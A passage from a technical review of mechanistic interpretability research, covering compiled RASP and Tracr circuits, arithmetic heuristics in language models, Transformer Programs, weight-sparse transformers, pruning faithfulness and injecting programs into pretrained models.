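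Every token matches itself, a problem that verbal descriptions tend to omit and that the arithmetic in the first step solves. At the first "John", the head splits its attention equally between "John" and the beginning of the sequence, and the contributions cancel (3/2 − 3/2 = 0). At the second "John", three positions each get a third of the attention, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The word "to" also occurs twice, so the inhibition head records it along with "John". This does no harm because the last head attends only to names.

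Compiling the circuit shows that the explanation is coherent, because the three steps, in this order, are enough to produce "Mary" on Rousell's example. But Rousell demonstrates each compiled circuit on only one example, so it isn't clear how reliably the circuits work on others.

Rousell's work shows much less about GPT-2, because he doesn't compare the compiled circuits with the model. For example, the compiled circuit recognises names from a list that Rousell supplied, but he says the original explanation leaves open how GPT-2 recognises them. MLP layers may be involved, but Variengien, who co-wrote the original paper, notes that it did not study them. When he later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, his first experiment left all the MLPs intact.

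The compiled circuit also has only one name-mover head, so removing it would leave nothing to copy the name. Gong and colleagues found that in GPT-2, other heads make up for most of the effect of removing all three name movers. A faithful program would need to include these heads and describe when they matter. Rousell acknowledges that TLang still needs better ways to represent computations spread over many components, along with the compression and noise that come from training.

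TLang may be more useful for building test models. Compiled circuits with overlapping variables and rotary embeddings would remove two differences between Tracr's models and language models, and researchers would still know the correct answer.

### Arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a short program, even though arithmetic has exact rules. No single neuron adds the numbers. Instead, each of the neurons they identified responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and favours the answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers between 90 and 100 and another might favour answers that end in 5, so together they favour 95.

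In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers along a helix, which lets them add partly by rotation, somewhat like moving the hands of a clock. The same year, Anthropic found that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, one path through the network estimates the sum while another computes the last digit.

These findings may be compatible, since a neuron that favours answers in a certain range could be part of the path that estimates the size. But the combined computation would differ from an ordinary program, which takes one exact step after another. Rousell thinks language models often compute many approximate values in parallel, and that researchers lack good concepts for reasoning about this. Such a computation could have a short description, but a method designed to find a few exact operations would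 probably miss it.

### Whether RASP predicts what pretrained models can do

The theory behind RASP might predict a language model's behaviour even if nobody can extract a program from the model. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, for small transformers trained from scratch, the existence of a C-RASP program predicts length generalisation much better than standard measures of a language's complexity. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this also holds for models pretrained on large amounts of text.

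In the copying tasks, the model repeats a string forwards or backwards. In the retrieval tasks, it receives a string and a query token, and has to give the token just before or just after the query in the string. If the query occurs several times, the instructions specify whether to use the first or the last occurrence. According to the theory, direction should make no difference. Copying strings with repeated tokens and retrieving from the last occurrence have no C-RASP program, but the other tasks do.

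Veitsman and colleagues first prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to do the tasks on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on individual tasks, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | C-RASP program exists | Prompted models | GPT-2 after fine-tuning, on longer inputs |
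|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no repeated tokens | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying, repeated tokens | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Imperfect |
| Retrieval, query occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieval, first of several occurrences | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieval, last of several occurrences | No | Poor | Imperfect |

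The theory predicts the prompted models' performance poorly. They are good at forward copying with repeated tokens, even though no program exists for that task, and poor at retrieving from the first of several occurrences, even though a program does exist. These results contradict the theory less than they seem to, because the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 tokens is short for these models. The theory also concerns what a transformer can learn when trained on a task, and learning some of these tasks may do little to help a model predict ordinary text.

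The difference between directions has a mechanistic explanation. Copying backwards requires an anti-induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token before it. Huang and colleagues extracted a program that does this from their small backward-copying network. In the pretrained model, anti-induction heads are weaker than induction heads. Removing the induction heads badly damaged forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and removing the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and largely eliminated the difference. These models therefore seem to contain at least two small program-like parts, and the training text influences how strong each one is.

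After fine-tuning, the theory's predictions were right for every task. This suggests that pretraining on text doesn't remove the limits the theory describes. But the result comes from one model, and Veitsman and colleagues counted only training runs in which the loss reached zero. Fine-tuning on a single task also makes a language model more like a task-trained one, so the result shows more about what a language model can be trained to do than about how it works before fine-tuning.

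The prompted models provide some evidence of the same limits on longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues asked them to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random Lorem Ipsum placeholder text. In copies of roughly the right length, the errors almost always began after an ambiguous token, meaning one with more than one possible successor in the paragraph. These are exactly the tokens where an induction head should have trouble. The evidence is weaker if a large share of the tokens were ambiguous, which is likely in text made from a small stock of words.

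The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly. Those passages must also have contained ambiguous tokens, so the models probably used meaning or grammar to choose between the possible continuations. If so, a simple induction program describes a language model best on meaningless text, which is the kind the model has seen least.

### Replacing parts of a model with code or words

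A more direct test of an explanation is to put it into the model in place of the part it explains. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention patterns. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of what a head attends to and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. After one round of feedback, they chose the best-fitting function for each head from all the functions written. They covered GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and BERT, at a total cost of about $150.

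They measured fit by dividing the attention that the program and the head have in common by the attention that either of them assigns. The average was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama, although the paper's appendix gives only 61 and 67 per cent for the first two. These figures are easier to reach than they look. Suppose that a head always gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token. A program that attends only to the first token then scores

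0.8 / (1 + 1 − 0.8) = 0.67

Many heads in language models attend mainly to the first token, and programs of this type fit a substantial share of the heads in GPT-2. Hayes and colleagues also found that the best program for a head was nearly always one written for a different head, which suggests that many of the programs describe general attention patterns more than the function of a particular head.

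Replacing heads in the running model is more informative. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those that fitted best, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. In GPT-2 and Llama, this did less damage than switching the same heads off. In TinyLlama, replacing heads was no different from switching them off until about a quarter had been replaced, so those heads probably had little effect on the model's predictions.

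The models also answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that their programs almost completely capture what these heads do. That seems too strong, because GPT-2 did about equally well on the same questions with up to half of its heads removed, and TinyLlama with up to a third.

The programs also explain only where a head attends. What the head copies, and everything the MLPs do, still comes from the original weights. The programs work from the text, so they can use existing software to parse sentences. A program that attends to the subject of a verb may therefore predict a head's attention well without explaining how the model finds the subject. Huang and colleagues' programs do explain how a model finds the tokens it attends to, because they are derived from the weights.

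In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of an MLP layer with explanations in plain English. They first trained a wider, sparser substitute for the layer and had a language model write an explanation for each of the substitute's neurons. They then had a language model predict from the explanations how active each neuron should be, and fed these predictions back into the network. The loss rose about as much as when they replaced the substitute layer's output with zeros. The explanations may have been true, but they were far too imprecise to reproduce what the layer computes.

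Huang and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain small programs for individual tasks, even if no simple program could express the whole model. This is still untested, because nobody seems to have used a method like theirs to extract a complete program for even one task from a language model. Their method is designed for models that represent positions the way GPT-2 does, and most newer models represent them differently. A fine-tuned GPT-2 like Veitsman and colleagues' would be a reasonable place to start, because it has the right architecture, performs one task and generalises to longer inputs.

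### How complete an account researchers still expect

Anthropic has probably gone furthest in tracing the computations of a large language model. Its attribution graphs show, for a single prompt, which of a model's internal features influenced which others as it produced its answer. To draw one, researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, so the graph may not match the original model exactly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Even a good graph explains only one prompt, not every input of a certain kind as a program would.

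According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools for monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

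The change is weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible, because Lindsey also gives practical reasons for it. The team had to investigate recent incidents of misbehaviour, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Kramár, who helped to create Tracr, and Conmy, who helped to create ACDC, are among its co-authors.

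Some researchers have become more optimistic, including Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have in common, whereas many researchers took it as a sign of superposition. He finds that nearly all neurons in the last layer of such a network are easy to interpret when it uses a newer architecture, even with the same size and training data.

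Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. It is unclear how anyone could measure such a percentage, but Hilton's estimate is so far from Cammarata's that they probably mean different things by "understanding".

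Goodfire has since published a more systematic study of language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are active on few inputs, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. Some neurons have exceptions to their descriptions. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

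If these results hold up, they would make it easier to choose the units of analysis, a problem Sharkey and colleagues considered open. They would not by themselves produce a program. GPT-2 Small alone has 36,864 MLP neurons, and a list of their descriptions would leave out how the neurons and attention heads work together. Paulo and Belrose's experiment suggests that descriptions can seem adequate to a reader and still be too vague to run.

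## Training networks so that they can be read as programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen avoided vague descriptions altogether by training networks that convert exactly into Python. This works on small synthetic tasks and some simple language tasks, but the programs are hundreds of lines long, and training often fails to find solutions that people can write by hand. Weaker constraints, such as setting most weights to zero, have produced working language models with fairly readable parts. These models need more neurons or far more computation than ordinary ones, and the evidence that ordinary models work the same way is only preliminary.

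### How a Transformer Program works

Like a Tracr model, a Transformer Program keeps its variables separate in the residual stream. Most of them are categorical, meaning they take one of k values. Each attention head uses one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value, and has a table of which key value matches each query value. If several positions match, the head attends only to the nearest, and if none do, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. This is more restrictive than RASP. For example, the usual sorting program starts by selecting all smaller numbers, which a single head can't easily do.

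Another kind of head counts matches instead of copying a value. For `frac_prevs`, with later positions hidden, it could count the x's so far, which gives 1, 1, 1, 2 for the input x a c x. The counts are whole numbers, so a later layer would have to turn them into fractions. Each MLP reads two variables and writes one, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

Gradient descent can't make these choices directly, because there is nothing halfway between reading `tokens` and reading `indices`. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a score for each option. During training, the network uses a random blend of the options, and a temperature controls how even the blend is. Ignoring the randomness, scores of 2 and 1 give a blend of 58 and 42 per cent at the starting temperature of 3, and practically 100 and 0 per cent at the final temperature of 0.01. After training, the highest-scoring option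 replaces each blend, and a script turns every head and MLP into a Python function made of `if` statements. The network's last step still adds up real-valued weights from a table as evidence for each possible output.

### Results on synthetic tasks

The table combines the original results with those in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026). For that paper, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained new Transformer Programs and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The original inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The line counts are for the original programs after automatic clean-up.

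| Task | Tokens correct (Friedman and colleagues) | Lines of code | Tokens correct (Lee and colleagues) | Whole answers correct (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each token's occurrences | 100% | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 99.8% | 635 | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 99.8% | 713 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.3% | 892 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.1% | 733 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
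| Counting tokens that are equally common | 98.4% | 423 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | – | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with hints | – | – | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Ordinary transformers do better than networks trained to be read as programs on most of the original tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but the gap between them grew to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

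The code is exact but long. A sorting program needs only two layers with one head each in RASP, while the best learned one has three layers with eight heads each. In a smaller sorting network, which still converts to about 300 lines, one head checks whether the input contains a 1 or a 4. A 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the start, and a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 further along. This heuristic is reasonable for short inputs, and the program combines many like it. So although the architecture guarantees that a network is a program, a reader may still find nothing in it that resembles a sorting algorithm.

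### Solutions that exist but training misses

Friedman and colleagues think that training is a bigger obstacle than the limits on what the network can express. Their best evidence comes from reversing a string. A two-layer Transformer Program can do this at any length by finding the end of the string, subtracting the current position and fetching the token at the resulting position. But with 16 tokens and up to 16 positions, networks trained from random values got only about 24 per cent of tokens right.

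They then set the correct attention heads and MLP inputs by hand and left the rest to training. Accuracy in three runs was 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 per cent. When they left either head's choice of variables or the second head's matching table to training, accuracy was between 14 and 44 per cent. Leaving only the MLP's choice of inputs to training had little effect on accuracy. The main difficulty is therefore finding attention patterns that work together, since each is of little use until the other is right.

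A compiler can also show that a solution exists without showing that training would find it. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler for transformers that use the same weights in every layer. The number of layers can depend on the input, which allows loops that RASP rules out, but the compiler has limited support for numerical computation and none for outputs that are probabilities. Its programs cover only a small part of the space of possible weights, so training may well produce weights that match none of them.

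The restrictions can also make programs larger. Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand and found that some operations took many layers or large lookup tables, although smaller versions may exist.

### Finding bugs in the code

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain an error that ordinary testing had missed. Their program for counting occurrences made no errors on its test set, but an automatic search for errors found that it answered "six" when the input was seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that an attention head had counted to seven correctly. No training example had required the answer seven, so the program could not output it.

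Another network with the same settings was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, and each of those 42 contained a number that appeared six or seven times. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts to the training data, five retrained networks answered every possible input correctly. Testing every input establishes whether a network is correct on inputs of up to seven numbers, but the number of inputs to test grows exponentially with their length.

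The program for ranking tokens by frequency was harder to understand. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the right answer is 4 3 1, but the program returned 4 4 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. In the final table of weights, this count lowered the score of answer 3 by 8.6 but that of answer 4 by only 1.4, so the program output 4 a second time. Lee and colleagues could trace this error to particular numbers but did not work out how the program ranks tokens in general.

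Converting a network into a program can also reduce accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network that was still blending its options got 90.5 per cent of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 per cent right. The program is faithful to a version of the network with its choices made final, but the version worth explaining in this case still blended them. With better training data, the final programs for addition reached 76.3 per cent.

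### Named entities and text classification

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on natural text. The programs learned to label the people, organisations and places in Reuters news articles, and to classify questions by type, film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, and news by topic. For the Reuters task, the simple baseline in the table gives each word its most common label, and the scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of labels that are right with the share of entities the network finds. For the other tasks, the baseline uses only which words occur, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

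| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, organisations and places | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The constraints appear to reduce performance very little here, and the Transformer Program beats the ordinary transformer on three of the five tasks. But the ordinary transformers were easy to match because they were small networks with no pretraining beyond their word vectors. On the last three tasks, a baseline that ignores word order does about as well as either network, so attention had little to add. Attention probably matters most for question types, where the ordinary transformer beats the baseline by 14 points and the Transformer Program by 3.

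None of these tasks involves predicting the next word. The network chooses among a few labels and doesn't need most of what a language model has to learn, so the results are weak evidence that Transformer Programs could model natural text.

The code for these tasks is readable in parts. The network that labels entities describes each word with four learned variables, each with 32 possible values. One value groups "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another groups "at" and "In" with "Saturday" and "match". An attention head copies this variable from the previous word. The program is more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word is in the group with "at" and "In".

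That rule is sensible, but other groups are less clear, such as one containing "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper". To follow a prediction, a reader has to look up words in a table of 10,000 entries and add up many small contributions. Friedman and colleagues describe their more complex programs as collections of readable functions rather than single algorithms. These collections resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models doing arithmetic, which suggests that even a fully readable network may not have a short explanation.

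### Later versions

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extended the framework to make it more expressive and easier to train. Lee and colleagues tried changes to the training procedure from this project and another one, but the changes did not consistently improve results across random seeds.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the variables from categories to ordinary numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, each attention head copies a number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers into one. The method then searches for a short formula that reproduces each MLP's outputs. One network learned to check whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Its raw code contains many constants, such as 3.57 and −0.41, but simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right when x and y are 0 or 1.

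The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, the earlier method for recurrent networks. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, to which MIPS doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so the success rate would be lower on an unselected set of tasks.

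The programs are more compact than those of Friedman and colleagues, but they are less strongly guaranteed to be faithful because the formulas are fitted to the network's behaviour. The architecture also somewhat limits what the network can express. Each head copies a single number, so combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer.

Another experiment shows why it is hard to draw conclusions about ordinary transformers from constrained ones. A Discrete Transformer normally uses an MLP to compute the larger of two numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. Both methods are correct, and which one training found depended on the architecture. A program from a constrained network may therefore explain an ordinary network trained on the same task, but researchers would still have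 to test it on the ordinary network.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a constraint loose enough for language modelling. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a variable over many of them.

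The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as much of the network as possible, replacing what it removed with average activations. At the same level of task performance, the circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

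The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and is about as readable as a compiled model. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, much as `frac_prevs` does for the letter "x", and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Because the average falls as the list gets longer, we can predict that the model will fail on long nested lists, and the full model does. Ordinary models of similar capability also fail on them, which is some evidence that they use a similar average, although other mechanisms could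 also get worse with length.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading ones. Larger sparse models can be more capable and easier to interpret, but the group had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract of the later conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still lists scaling beyond that size while preserving interpretability as a challenge.

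### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Small circuits can mislead if the search for them creates a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on a question-mark task.

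The post then tests the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence about what the full model does.

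In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two people. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second person. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right about 81 per cent of the time. Layer normalisation contributes to the problem because it scales up the weak signal that remains after pruning. When the author fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

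These results aren't evidence against sparse training itself. The author also replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen sets of components instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), they set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that picks out such places. If the function is a good description, restoring the weight only where it applies should recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should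 recover at most 25 per cent.

On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed, as did 9.6 per cent in a sparse model trained on simple stories. Only 1.5 per cent passed in an ordinary model trained on the same stories, and 0.4 per cent in the language model Pythia-70M. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and the descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it does.

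### Limiting the number of active neurons

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may be a less demanding constraint. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but uses only the 8 most active ones for any token. An ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts text equally well, so the constrained model needs layers eight times as wide to match it.

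A language model given descriptions of neurons correctly predicted whether they would be active 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent of the time for the ordinary model. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95 per cent of its normal probability, and the median number needed was 12. The test sets the other neurons to zero but leaves the attention layers in place, so the neurons it keeps are only part of the mechanism. Setting neurons to zero also raises the same doubts about faithfulness as pruning does.

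Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to see how the cost grows. If M is the width of the MLP layers and K the number of active neurons, the prediction loss is roughly proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. This is encouraging, but all 35 models are tiny, and the formula doesn't predict whether neurons would stay readable in a model trained on much more than children's stories.

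### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model before every layer. The aim is for a model that combines layers from both to still predict text well. This reverses Baker's distillation, in which the trained network imitates a readable one.

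The group then changed a variable in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model. When they switched the variable for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the ordinary model contains some version of both variables, but don't show that it computes them as the sparse model does. The group also chose both variables by hand, and the models were small, with only four layers.

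Another approach is to make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues the training of models such as GPT-2 so that attention uses fewer connections. Across tasks, the circuits before and after this training overlap by only about 40 to 50 per cent. The method is meant to reorganise the model into something simpler, so some change is expected, but an explanation of the sparse version would be only partly true of the original model.

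Korznikov and colleagues instead trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate a sparse one. After training, each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This gives researchers an example of superposition in a network trained on natural text, where they already know which neurons an interpretability method should recover.

On the sparse model, transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, recovered the layer's neurons better than sparse autoencoders did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47. However, the transcoder had almost the same structure as the layer it was imitating, including the width and the number of active neurons, so its advantage could be smaller on an ordinary layer.

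### Planting a program in a language model

In *Tracr-Injection* (2025), Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a pretrained language model to carry out a RASP program. They note that transformers can represent such algorithms, but training on natural text seldom favors learning them. They injected three algorithms and could decode each program's variables from a particular subspace of the residual stream. The models also did better than a baseline on inputs unlike those in training, which suggests that they used the program to some extent.

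The method can't show how a language model stores the algorithms it learns by itself, because the training determines where the planted variables go. It could be more useful for testing tools. Gupta and colleagues' semi-synthetic models perform only the tasks their known circuits implement, whereas a planted program shares its network with everything the model learned from text. To recover the program, a decompiler would have to separate it from everything else in the network, which tests on single-task networks don't require.
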